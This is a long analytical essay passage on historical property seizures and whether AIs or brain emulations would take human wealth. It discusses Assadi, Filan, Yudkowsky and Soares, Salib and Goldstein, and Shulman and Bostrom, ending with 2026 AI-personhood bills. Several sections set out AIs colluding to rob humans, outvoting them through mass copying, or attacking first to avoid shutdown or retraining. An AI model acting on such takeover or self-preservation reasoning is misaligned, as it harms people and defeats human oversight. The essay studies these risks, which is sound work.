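Takers in a hurry relied more on force. The Ottoman deportations and the removal of Japanese Americans took place in wartime, and Soviet leaders wanted collective farms in place before the spring sowing of 1930. But a taker that controls the judges, as the Russian government does, can take wealth quickly without force.

Force was also more attractive when someone else paid for the soldiers, as Anderson and McChesney predicted for the American frontier. Cotton planters and Californian vegetable growers both gained from taxpayer-funded removals. The Soviet and Ottoman governments saved on wages by relying on men who took loot as their pay.

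Having no allies made owners easier to rob but did not determine how their property was taken. German Jews had almost as little outside help as Armenians, yet they lost most of their property to tax offices. Allies seem to have more effect on how much owners are paid. The game-theory paper *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) models a settler state that uses violence to pay less for Indigenous land. In the model, when activists reduce the burdens on Indigenous people, the state uses less violence and pays more.

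When assets were about to disappear, officials used force only where they could not freeze them by administrative order. German officials could block emigrants' bank accounts, but Soviet officials had no such control over cattle, and some seized farms early instead. Of the four conditions, speed and assets that nobody can freeze seem to best explain force against property itself. Cheap soldiers and a lack of allies better explain why governments could treat the owners so badly.

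### The cases that the table leaves out

All seven cases are in the table because someone took property, so they can't show how often the strong leave owners alone, or whether the four conditions are just as common where no one takes property. The table probably also overstates how often takers use law, because looters don't leave files for historians as a tax office does.

This limits how well the table can test Guive Assadi's argument that rational expropriation mostly happens between groups that do not share a legal system. In five of the seven cases the owners lived under the taker's law, and most were the taker's citizens or subjects, so sharing a legal system is clearly not enough to protect a group. It might still make seizure much rarer. The table cannot show whether it does, because it omits the far larger number of groups that shared a legal system and kept their property.

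Latin America offers a better comparison, because researchers have also counted the rulers there who took little. Albertus looked for large expropriations by autocrats between 1935 and 2008, meaning the taking of more than 3 percent of cultivable land in a year, or of firms in oil, gas, mining or banking. He found that 12 of 18 countries had at least one. The rulers responsible stayed in office for a median of 5 years, compared with 1.5 years for all the region's autocrats.

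That gap overstates the effect of expropriation. A ruler who falls within months has little time to expropriate anyone, so rulers who did expropriate would have had longer tenures even if it did nothing to help them. Also, six of the 31 entries on the list are Mexican presidents, who served fixed six-year terms. Without them, the median is 4 years.

Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *If You're Against Them You're With Us*, tested the idea statistically on Latin American dictators from 1950 to 2002 and found that those who carried out large expropriations were more likely to survive in office. They argue that a new dictator's backers, often army officers, worry that he will make a deal with the old economic elite and drop them, and that destroying that elite leaves him with nobody else to turn to.

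An appendix, *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation*, models this as a game. In an example with invented figures, the old elite's wealth is 100 and the dictator can take 60 of it for himself. If he leaves the elite alone, his backers attempt a coup that succeeds half the time.

- A disloyal dictator who leaves the elite alone keeps the whole 60 if he survives, so he expects 30. If he expropriates the elite, he gets 60 but loses an ally worth 40 to him, which leaves 20. He does not expropriate.
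- A loyal dictator would have shared the 60 equally with his backers, so by leaving the elite alone he expects only 15. Losing the elite costs him just 10, so expropriation leaves him with 50. He expropriates.

The backers can then treat expropriation as proof of loyalty. But if a coup is too likely to succeed, expropriation no longer proves loyalty. With an 80 percent chance of success, the disloyal dictator expects a payoff of only 12 from leaving the elite alone, so he expropriates too.

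Peru broadly fits the theory. Albertus compared its 23 departments year by year and found the most expropriations where land was most unequal and large estates most numerous. Raising inequality from one standard deviation below the average to one above it roughly doubled the number of expropriations. Neither rural poverty nor earlier guerrilla violence reliably predicted where the government would take land. Owners received about 10 percent of the land's 1967 market value, mostly in bonds that inflation made nearly worthless. The generals doubled the size of the military and more than quintupled its funding.

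The earlier formula for a taker's net gain has no term for loyalty, so it would not predict a seizure that loses money but secures the ruler's position. It also counts the owners' wealth only as something to gain. The Peruvian landowners had used their wealth to pay for coups and press campaigns, which was a large part of why the generals wanted to end their power. Humans whose fortunes could still decide a struggle between rival digital factions might be in danger for the same reason.

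### Owners who kept their wealth

India's princes lost power twice and stayed rich for a long time. By about 1820 most of them had accepted British supremacy, but they kept their palaces and most of their revenues. The East India Company annexed several of their states in the following decades. Most princes stayed loyal during the 1857 uprising, and the British government then took over from the Company and promised to respect its treaties with them. The government wanted allies, and the princes governed about two-fifths of the subcontinent for it at their own expense. Their usefulness protected them until the British left in 1947.

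The new Indian government then needed the princes' signatures to unite the country. In return it guaranteed each ruler a yearly tax-free payment called a privy purse, usually capped at 1 million rupees, and put the guarantee in the constitution of 1950. By 1970 the purses cost about 48 million rupees a year, roughly a thousandth of the central government's spending, but they had become an embarrassment to a government campaigning against poverty.

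In September 1970 a constitutional amendment to abolish the purses failed in the upper house by less than one vote. The president immediately withdrew recognition from all the princes by order, which would have ended the payments anyway. The Supreme Court struck down the order in December. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called an election and won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house. India's Parliament then passed *The Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971*, which abolished the purses and deleted the two articles that protected the princes.

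The constitutional promise had lasted 21 years. The court enforced it against the president but could not stop a majority large enough to amend the constitution. Even then, in the Rajya Sabha debate *The Rulers of Indian State (Abolition of Privileges) Bill, 1972* (1972), the law minister proposed transitional measures so that the former rulers could "adjust progressively to the changed circumstances". Many families also kept their private property, according to GKToday's *Privy purse in India*, although limits on landholding took much of their farmland. The laws that protected their palaces also protected every other Indian's house, so Parliament could not weaken them as easily as it had abolished a privilege of fewer than 300 people.

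White South Africans negotiated their protection before they gave up power. Albertus and Menaldo's *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* describes how the outgoing apartheid government secured a place in the cabinet for the first five years of democracy, vetoes for whites in some local governments, and job security for soldiers, police and civil servants. The constitution also protects property, and a writer in the Daily Maverick blames that protection for leaving the country's wealth with the apartheid elite. A government audit in 2017 found that whites, about 8 percent of the population, still owned 72 percent of the farmland held by individuals. The new government also needed investment, and the farms fed the cities, so it had practical reasons for restraint.

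Such arrangements are common. By Albertus and Menaldo's count, 66 percent of the democracies founded between 1800 and 2006 started out with a constitution written under dictatorship. They argue that the protection weakens once the old rulers die, because reserved seats and immunities expire with them and their heirs find it harder to act together. An economic crisis can then give reformers a chance to act. In South Africa, most of the formal guarantees of 1994 ran out within a few years, but the property clause has lasted three decades. In January 2025 the president signed an act that allows the state to take land without payment in some cases, such as when the owner has abandoned it.

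## Whether digital minds would have reason to respect human property

India's princes and white South Africans kept much of their wealth partly because the new rulers still needed something from them, such as signatures or harvests. Humans who did no useful work would have to hope that digital minds had some other reason not to take their wealth. Most writers who expect such restraint argue that the same laws would protect the digital minds' own property.

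### Ems and Caplan's arithmetic

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will become the retirees of a world run by ems. Hanson writes that ems may be reluctant to take humans' property if both groups rely on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if ems keep many direct social ties to humans.

Bryan Caplan objected that ems think so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, he wrote, the chance per human year would be around 40 percent. That figure implies about 100 generations, since the chance that at least one of 100 expropriates humanity is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39.4 percent.

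In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". He expected the em era to last only a year or two of human time, and could say little about what might follow. In June 2016 Caplan answered that his own argument made it likely that humans would be wiped out within one year, and asked Hanson what was wrong with it. Caplan's figures don't quite support "likely", because the chance they imply passes one half only after about 1.4 human years and reaches 63 percent after two.

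The assumption that every generation runs the same risk is weaker. If the risk started at 0.5 percent and halved every ten generations, as respect for property became a habit, the cumulative risk would never reach 10 percent. But the risk might instead grow as ems came to know fewer humans. Neither Hanson nor Caplan has evidence for any particular rate. Caplan is right, though, that a promise to humans would have to last far longer in em time. India's constitution protected the princes' payments for 21 years. Ems who lived through 1,000 years in each human year would live through 21 years in about eight human days.

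### Why nobody seizes Alaska

Guive Assadi has made the most detailed case that AIs would refrain from taking human property. He proposes that AIs with stable goals should be able to earn wages, refuse work, own property and make contracts. Humans could no longer own these AIs, but they could own land, data centres and companies, and live on the income. He doesn't assume that anyone would want to hire humans.

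Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He grants that other Americans care somewhat about Alaskans, but thinks the bigger reason they hold back is that, after such a seizure, everyone would wonder who was next, and people would work and invest less.

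Whether a seizure is worthwhile also depends on how much each person would gain. Dividing $1 trillion among roughly 340 million other Americans would give each about $3,000. Someone who already owns $300,000 would, on average, lose more than they gained if the seizure raised their chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point.

Assadi expects AIs to differ in ability, with newer models overtaking older ones. The weakest AIs might earn good wages for a while, but they would expect to become obsolete and live on their savings. They would then be in the same position as the humans, so they have reason to oppose any rule that lets the useful take property from the useless. The most capable AIs might never expect to become obsolete, but they would still employ and trade with weaker ones. Seizing human property could cost the strongest AIs more than it brought in if the weaker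 AIs went on strike, or demanded higher wages because they no longer felt safe.

None of this requires AIs to like humans. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy them, and it would compare how many it expected to get that way with how many it might get from a risky revolt. Assadi also points out that hunter-gatherers often ridicule, and sometimes kill, skilled hunters who refuse to share. He infers that secure property rests on people's need to coordinate rather than on a human instinct, so minds without human instincts could respect it too.

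### Filan's objections

In episode 48 of the AXRP podcast, Filan questioned Assadi on all of this in 2026. He mainly doubted that the other states relate to Alaska as AIs would relate to humans. Alaskans work, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their place, but humans might be the only group that produced nothing. AIs could then agree to exclude the idle owners and protect everyone who did at least some useful work.

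Assadi replied that the weaker AIs would one day be idle owners too. Filan thought this likely but not certain, because engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, unlike human brains, and technical progress might eventually end. Assadi suggested that fashions would still change, so the AIs best at making one fad might be poor at making the next. That seems a weak basis for human property. Assadi's main reply is much stronger if AIs keep becoming obsolete, as they have so far.

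Filan also pointed out that the strongest AIs could be tempted to destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors don't have this temptation. Americans who conquered Alaska, for example, could not fill it with copies of themselves. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might wreck their own data centre first, much as Soviet peasants slaughtered their cattle. Whether they could would depend on how well someone else had secured the machines.

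Filan then suggested that one AI robbing humans could set off a chain reaction. Perhaps no AI would gain by robbing humans, but each might have a 0.5 percent chance of doing it anyway. He used the same number as Caplan, but here the risk adds up across AIs instead of generations. With 20 independent AIs, the chance that at least one tries is about 10 percent, and with 1,000 it is over 99 percent. Once one AI has done it, the others have less reason to hold back.

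Assadi found this somewhat concerning, and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the whole system. Ordinary burglary does not end private property, so a single attempted theft need not lead to more. The danger is a thief too powerful for the rest to stop. Filan gave the example of Andrew Jackson, whom the United States could hardly have policed while he was its president.

They also argued about animals, which humans take from without worrying about setting a precedent. Assadi said people cannot trade with ants or pigs because they cannot explain an offer to them. An ice cream seller on a beach may never understand how Amazon is organized, but he understands a sale, and Amazon does not take his cart. Filan replied that a pig's wish to stay alive is easy to understand, but people still don't spare pigs as an example to future AIs.

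According to Assadi, that is because most people have never thought about future AIs, while AIs will know that better ones are coming. He added that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian. Filan guessed that vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk but still a minority. This is weak evidence that fear of a stronger successor doesn't make most people kinder to the weak. It is weak because people who work on AI risk may think that eating pigs won't affect what AIs do, but nothing else in the conversation comes closer to a real test.

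### Indian removal and Tasmania

Assadi considers the removal of the Cherokee a blunder by those who took their land. In his account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native nations to adopt intensive farming, which would require perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". The Cherokee took up such farming, but Andrew Jackson broke the government's agreements with them anyway, partly out of racism and partly because the government could not keep settlers off their land. This gave nations further west good reason to fight rather than negotiate.

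Even on this reading, the example is not very reassuring for humans. Assadi told Filan that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though not necessarily just, so a sensible taker would still have ended up with about nine-tenths of the land. The distrust Assadi describes also came from other Native nations. There is little sign that white landowners expected to lose their own farms next, and New York lenders willingly financed planters on the land that the Cherokee and their neighbours had lost. Removal made later wars more likely but did little to frighten American investors, whereas in the Alaska example the takers' own side becomes afraid.

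Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many skills. The British arrived around 1800 and found no central authority to negotiate with. Settlers and Tasmanians killed each other in scattered fighting, and the authorities moved the survivors to a penal settlement, where most died. Assadi calls the Tasmanians basically extinct, though their descendants still live on the island.

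He argues that the case of humans and AIs would differ from Tasmania, where the technological gap was enormous and the two sides had never shared a system of property. He accepts that the gap between humans and AIs may one day be just as large, but by then they would have lived under the same property law for a long time. His argument therefore depends largely on the shared law, yet in five of the seven seizures compared earlier, the owners lived under the taker's law and lost their property anyway.

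### The exceptions and the odds

The argument fails if one AI, or one tightly coordinated group, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy, because it would then no longer need trading partners to trust it. This could happen in a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs write better AI software, which makes them better at writing the next version.

Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient. The improved AIs then supply more research effort, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort raises efficiency by only 41 percent, and progress slows. Assadi thinks r may be about as likely as not to have exceeded 1 in recent years. But the supply of chips and data was also growing then, and there would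 be no time to add much more of either during an explosion. In January 2026 he put the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 percent.

In the interview with Filan, Assadi estimated the risk of human extinction, slavery or something similar at 5 to 10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. The figures exclude smaller losses. Assadi still expects wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property, so he is not predicting a 90 percent chance that humans will keep their shares.

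### Minds that can inspect each other

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods, reject the whole approach. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, they argue that a single AI might well take control, or that several might jointly build one successor. They add that even if many AIs needed property law among themselves, those AIs could leave humans out of it. People who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that he will steal from his neighbours, and an AI could likewise rob humans without other AIs thinking it a thief.

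They add that AIs might be able to check whether a partner is honest by examining its mind, while human traders have to guess from past behaviour. AIs might also be able to redesign themselves to make this easier. Two AIs could supervise the building of a third that both trusted to act for them. Humans could not join such a deal, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

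Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and a party helping to build a shared enforcer could hide a back door in it. Even if inspection worked, an AI could learn only whether its contemporaries would stop after robbing humans. It could not inspect models that nobody has built yet, which are the ones Assadi's weaker AIs have reason to fear. Inspection would remove that fear only if today's AIs could also control how their successors turned out.

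Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running over a board marked with options. They cannot predict the exact day the arrangement would collapse, but they are confident that humans would soon hold nearly all the power, because the law would be too far out of line with what each side could do.

The prediction about the mice is surely right, but not only because mice are helpless. Babies and people with severe dementia own large fortunes, and courts and trustees usually protect them. Every adult was once a baby and may one day have dementia, or has relatives in that position, but no one expects to be in the position of a mouse. The Native children in Oklahoma whose court-appointed guardians robbed them had the same legal status as other wards, but the guardians did not expect their own children to be treated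 that way. Humans would be safer if digital minds saw them as something like elderly relatives, which is more plausible for ems than for other AIs.

### Safety through trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to have rights to make contracts, own property and sue, but for a different reason. They start from today's law, under which a company may switch off or retrain any AI whose goals it dislikes. An AI that expects this has reason to attack first, and humans who expect an attack have reason to act first. The table gives their illustrative payoffs, with the humans' listed first.

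| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. A treaty not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

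Small contracts can be enforced, however. Humans might sell an AI some computing time in return for a vaccine. In the model, each deal gives both sides a payoff of 3, and a side that breaks its word has to pay damages. After 1,667 deals each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by a successful attack. Peace is then each side's best choice as long as it expects the other to keep the peace. If either side expects an attack, it still does better to attack, so the new rights also serve as a signal of peaceful intentions.

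The model leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein think would simply increase the number of deals required. That is true only at low discount rates. If waiting for the next deal reduces its value by more than 0.06 percent, the gains never add up to 5,000, however long the trading goes on. An AI can also trade peacefully for years and attack later, so humans' protection at any moment depends on the value of the trade still to come.

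Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore depends on human work staying valuable, which they argue it could for a long time. Suppose a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour. That time is worth $500 to her, so she gains by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant is slower. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to look after its servers and keep its own computing for tasks it valued more. But if the AI were short of energy, which humans also need to stay alive, it would do better to cut off their supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that once humans have nothing left to trade, AIs will again do best by taking everything.

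Their proposal is also a poor fit for a world with a digital majority. They would not let AIs copy themselves without oversight, because a huge population of cooperating copies could remove the incentive for peace. Their model has only two players, humans and AIs, so it cannot represent one AI's fear of another, which Assadi relies on.

Dwarkesh Patel's comparison of humans with pensioners falls somewhere between the two arguments. In a post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he argues that companies run by AIs could in theory build their own civilization in the desert, but would grow much faster by leasing car factories and buying power from humans, so AIs that stayed within the law would outcompete those that left. He adds that taxpayers might well revolt or move away at a 99 percent tax rate, and that AIs should not face anything similar.

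That condition might be hard to meet. American workers keep most of their pay and expect to draw a pension themselves. In Hanson's scenario, most ems earn little more than subsistence wages while humans live well on what they own. Those ems might see humans as landlords rather than pensioners. The leverage Patel describes also shrinks as digital minds build or buy their own factories.

### Whether the takers would stop at humans

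Most of the disagreement is about whether digital minds would trust one another to stop after taking from humans. If they would, they could rob humans and still feel safe. If not, each of them has a selfish reason to defend human property.

Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and digital minds would seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. A digital mind with wealth w would then own w/(1 − h). If the precedent of seizing property gives it a chance p of losing everything later, its expected wealth is (1 − p) × w/(1 − h), which is more than w only if p is smaller than h. When humans own 1 percent of all wealth, a digital mind should oppose the seizure if it adds more than one percentage point to its own risk of losing everything. When humans own half, the added risk would have to exceed 50 points. On this reasoning, human property is in most danger early on, when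 humans still own most things, and becomes safer as its share of total wealth shrinks.

The calculation applies only to digital minds with savings. If competition had pushed wages down to subsistence, most of the digital majority might own almost nothing. They would gain from an equal division of human wealth and have little of their own to lose. Under Assadi's argument, humans would then be protected only if the digital minds with property could also stop the rest.

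History suggests that it matters how the takers decide whose property to take. Rules based on wealth have tended to change. Peru lowered its limit on coastal estates, Soviet officials counted ordinary peasants as kulaks, and Russian owners have found that loyalty no longer protects them. Rules based on ancestry were more stable. Most non-Jewish Germans did not lose their property to the levies on Jews, and white Americans kept theirs when the government took Native land. Assadi cites the pastor Martin Niemöller, an early supporter of Hitler who turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish descent in his own congregation. But the regime was still applying a rule about ancestry, which covered more people than Niemöller had assumed.

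A rule that allowed taking property only from humans would be one of the steadier ones, and any digital mind could easily check whether it was exempt. A rule that targeted only idle owners would reassure digital minds much less, because older AIs would gradually become idle owners themselves. Assadi's story about obsolete AIs therefore answers Filan's proposed idle-owner rule well, but it is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose AIs rob people because they are human.

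Assadi replies that he sees no reason why conflicts should divide AIs from humans, since mixed groups could just as well form on each side. He thinks enslaving the AIs is the most likely way to create such a division. Emulations of humans (ems) would make the two groups even harder to separate. Filan would count an em as human, and an em might expect to inherit a biological sister's savings.

Financial ties could also protect humans, even if digital minds were sure that their own property would never be taken next. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition took everything its victims owned, and many of those victims were merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants could not collect debts from the Inquisition's prisoners, so they became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese at all. Salib and Goldstein also cite an experiment in which Israelis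 given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

Digital minds that had lent to humans, or owned companies jointly with them, would lose money if human property were seized carelessly, which is close to what Hanson meant by connected financial systems. Whoever seized the property could avoid much of that loss by first paying the humans' creditors and partners.

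## What a digital majority could take through legislation and courts

Digital minds might be able to take human property without breaking any law. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds had the same political rights as humans, democratic principles would entitle an overwhelming digital majority to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights.

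### Votes and basic income

Suppose a country has one digital mind for every 100 humans. The digital population keeps doubling, the human population stays the same, and all humans and digital minds vote. The last column of the table shows what each would receive if the government had enough money to pay every human $20,000 a year but split it equally among all humans and digital minds.

| Doublings | Digital minds per 100 humans | Digital share of votes | Equal yearly payment |
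|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | $19,802 |
| 6 | 64 | 39% | $12,195 |
| 7 | 128 | 56% | $8,772 |
| 8 | 256 | 72% | $5,618 |
| 9 | 512 | 84% | $3,268 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 99.4% | $121 |

If digital minds start with 1 percent of the votes, they win a majority once their number has doubled seven times, two-thirds after eight doublings and more than three-quarters after nine. If their number doubled every month, as Hanson guessed an em economy would, humans who cast 99 percent of the votes in one congressional election would cast about one vote in 168,000 in the next, two years later.

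Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income, which many people have proposed for humans who lose their jobs to AI. If digital minds have as good a claim to it as humans do, a fast-growing digital population could soon exhaust what the state can raise. An equal payment would fall below what a human needs to live, towards the much lower cost of running a digital mind. Digital minds would also work and pay taxes, which would add to the fund. But if competition kept their wages close to their running costs, each new mind would be entitled to a full share while adding very little revenue.

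Basing government payments on how much recipients benefit would be worse for humans. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. In that case, a government that spent its money where it would sustain the most life would spend none on humans.

A basic income could also transfer human wealth to digital minds, even if the law treated everyone alike and never mentioned humans. If the government funded it with a tax on land and shares, and humans owned most of both, 84 percent of the money would go to digital minds after nine doublings.

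### What a constitution could stop

Under the United States Constitution, a digital majority could force owners to sell their property but would have to pay them "just compensation", normally the market price. In Hawaii, 72 private landowners once held 47 percent of the land. A 1967 law let the state condemn residential land and sell it to the tenants living on it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent in 1984.

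Late compensation also loses much of its value in a fast-growing economy. If share prices doubled every month and an owner had to wait a year to be paid the price on the day of the taking, without interest, the payment would be 1/4,096 of what the shares were worth by then.

The government owes no compensation for a tax. In 1934 the Supreme Court upheld Washington State's tax of 15 cents a pound on margarine, and said that a tax was not invalid just because it might destroy a business. A federal wealth tax might count as a "direct" tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population. But the states already tax land, and a simple majority in a state legislature can often raise the rate.

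The majority would need a constitutional amendment to abolish the duty to pay compensation. Two-thirds of both houses of Congress can propose one, or two-thirds of the states can call a convention to do so. Three-quarters of the states (38 of 50) must then ratify it. Each state counts equally, and the 38 smallest have about two-fifths of the population. If digital minds could choose their state of residence by choosing a data centre, they could outnumber humans in all 38 after their population had doubled six times, while humans were still a majority nationally.

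A digital majority might not need a constitutional amendment to take human wealth. Congress sets the number of Supreme Court justices by ordinary statute, so a party that controlled Congress and the presidency could add justices who read the Constitution's property protections more narrowly.

Some constitutions put certain principles beyond amendment, but property is usually not among them. India's Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that Parliament could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". Five years later, Parliament removed property from the list of fundamental rights, and it has stayed off the list. Germany's constitution makes the protection of human dignity permanent, and in 2010 its constitutional court derived a right to a minimum income from that protection. Such a right might keep humans fed under a hostile majority, but it would not protect their wealth above that minimum.

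A large enough majority could therefore lawfully change all of these domestic protections except permanent guarantees like Germany's, and could change some protections by ordinary statute. Investment treaties would protect owners for longer because they let owners claim compensation abroad, but a government can withdraw from those too.

### Copies and votes

A limit on copying or on copies' votes, by contrast, could prevent a digital voting majority from forming. Democracies give every adult a vote and generally let people have as many children as they like. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, has for years described the problem that would arise if AIs had both rights. The Boston Globe's *Robots need civil rights too* (2017) quotes him asking what would happen if an AI could make 10 million versions of itself every second, a rate at which it would outnumber all living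 humans in about 14 minutes. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Robot rights rule* (2015) describes his dilemma as whether to take away "the fundamental right to copy, or the deep, democratic right to participate".

Companies have already let one person multiply his votes on a small scale. In 2019, according to Spotlight Delaware (2025), officials in Newark, Delaware, discovered that a property developer had voted 31 times on behalf of his companies, and the city then banned such voting. Forming a company is cheap, so he could add votes much as a digital mind could by copying itself.

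Fenwick Island, Delaware, still lets companies and trusts that own property there vote, but each person may vote only once, whether as a resident or for a company. Bloomberg Law's *Corporations Eligible to Vote in Some Elections* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed a challenge to these rules in May, citing "the principle of one person/entity/one vote". The judge called the idea of HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, controlling a small town frightening and "the stuff of science fiction", according to WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’*. The case is now before the state Supreme Court, where Free Speech For People (2026) filed a brief in July opposing the ruling.

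Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share one vote with them. An AI that made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy. Other options are a quota on new minds or a required deposit large enough to cover each new mind's needs. To test whether such rules are fair, they ask what human societies would do if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely limit this, so a similar limit on digital minds would not necessarily be prejudice.

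Making copies share one vote works best when the copies are exact. A company could train a million slightly different minds that all support the same party, and officials would have to decide how much two minds must differ before each gets its own vote. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) make a broader point in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote in its present form.

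Humans would have to set such limits before digital minds have a majority, because afterward they would need that majority's consent. While the limits hold, digital voters cannot outvote humans to repeal them.

### Laws that name humans and laws that do not

A digital majority could pass a law that explicitly took property from biological humans, or a general law that mostly affected them. American courts are more suspicious of laws that name certain groups, such as races. In Oyama v. California, the Oyamas kept their land because the state's rule singled out some children by their parents' origin. If a law doesn't name a group, a challenger usually has to prove that the legislature meant to discriminate, not just that the law has unequal effects.

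A land value tax is one example of a general law. If a data centre would pay $500,000 a year to rent the plot under a human's house, a tax of 80 percent of that rent would cost the owner $400,000 a year. He would have to sell unless his savings had grown as fast as land values. Many Native American owners of allotted land lost it to property tax in much the same way.

The general tax would be easier to defend in court than the law that named humans, but it would probably alarm other digital owners more, because they would owe it too. A majority that had already amended the constitution or chosen the judges would have less to fear from courts, so it could more safely pass the law that named humans.

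Some general laws would avoid both problems. A statute might give all owners one hour to answer a claim against their title. To a mind that thought a thousand times faster than a human, that hour would feel like six weeks. Humans would lose property while they slept, and digital owners would have little reason to object. I think this sort of rule would be more dangerous to humans than open discrimination or high taxes, because it would harm almost nobody else.

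### The law at the end of 2026

For now, AI systems cannot vote or own property. They are not legal persons under American law, and AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to prevent them from becoming so. Salib and Goldstein, who want to give AI systems property and contract rights, describe them as the property of the companies that make them.

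Idaho passed the first state law against AI personhood in 2022. Utah followed in 2024, and Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects. In April 2026 Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI, software and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in its code. The House vote was 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

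AI Frontiers also lists North Dakota's 2023 law as a ban, but *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) shows that legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill. The enacted law gives a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill defines AI as any software or machine that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, which would probably include brain emulations. If someone had their brain emulated before dying, the emulation might not be able to keep their house.

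The Ohio bill has not become law, and *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that legislators would probably miss their December deadline. Oklahoma's House passed a personhood ban by 94 to 2 in March, but *HB3546* (BillTrack50, 2026) lists it as dead since May. Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel is preparing another ban, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

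These laws change little at present. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personhood on their own, which leaves the decision to legislatures that humans elect. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of them has an expiry date or requires a review as the science develops. It also reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court for violating the separation of powers.

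The laws protect human property less than their wording suggests, since a later legislature can repeal any of them by an ordinary vote. AI Frontiers prefers narrower bans on specific rights, such as voting, and warns that a single company could otherwise create huge numbers of digital voters. A ban on voting matters most for preventing lawful seizure. AIs that could own property but not vote would have no direct way to rewrite property law, although they could still spend money lobbying the humans who do.

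### A small share of a much larger total

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that humans should keep all the power. They compare three ways of dividing the world's resources between humans and digital minds that gain far more well-being from the same resources. Humans could get everything, the digital minds could get everything, or the digital minds could get 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent.

Someone who cares only about total well-being should find the third option about 99.99 percent as good as giving digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 percent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make total wealth so much larger. Both sides could therefore gain by agreeing to the third option before either knew who would win.

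Whether humans gain from a 0.01 percent share depends on how much the economy has grown. If they own practically everything today, that share matches their present wealth only once total wealth is 10,000 times as large, which takes a little over 13 doublings. After 20 doublings, it would be about 105 times their present wealth. Humans who accepted the share too early would be very poor until the economy had grown enough. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman say one could make a plausible but weaker case for leaving humanity a much larger share, such as 10 percent.

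Shulman and Bostrom find this compromise much harder to keep than to describe. Once digital minds outnumber and outpace humans, humans need an institution that protects them indefinitely. Humans' small share of wealth helps a little, since seizing it would make the digital minds only 0.01 percent richer on average. But India's Parliament abolished the privy purses even though they also cost the state very little.

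One of their proposals is to create a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the bargain and will design their successors to want the same. They compare this to how societies support the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family at some expense. They are less sure that it is right to engineer someone's preferences to secure their consent, since many people would object to doing that to human children.

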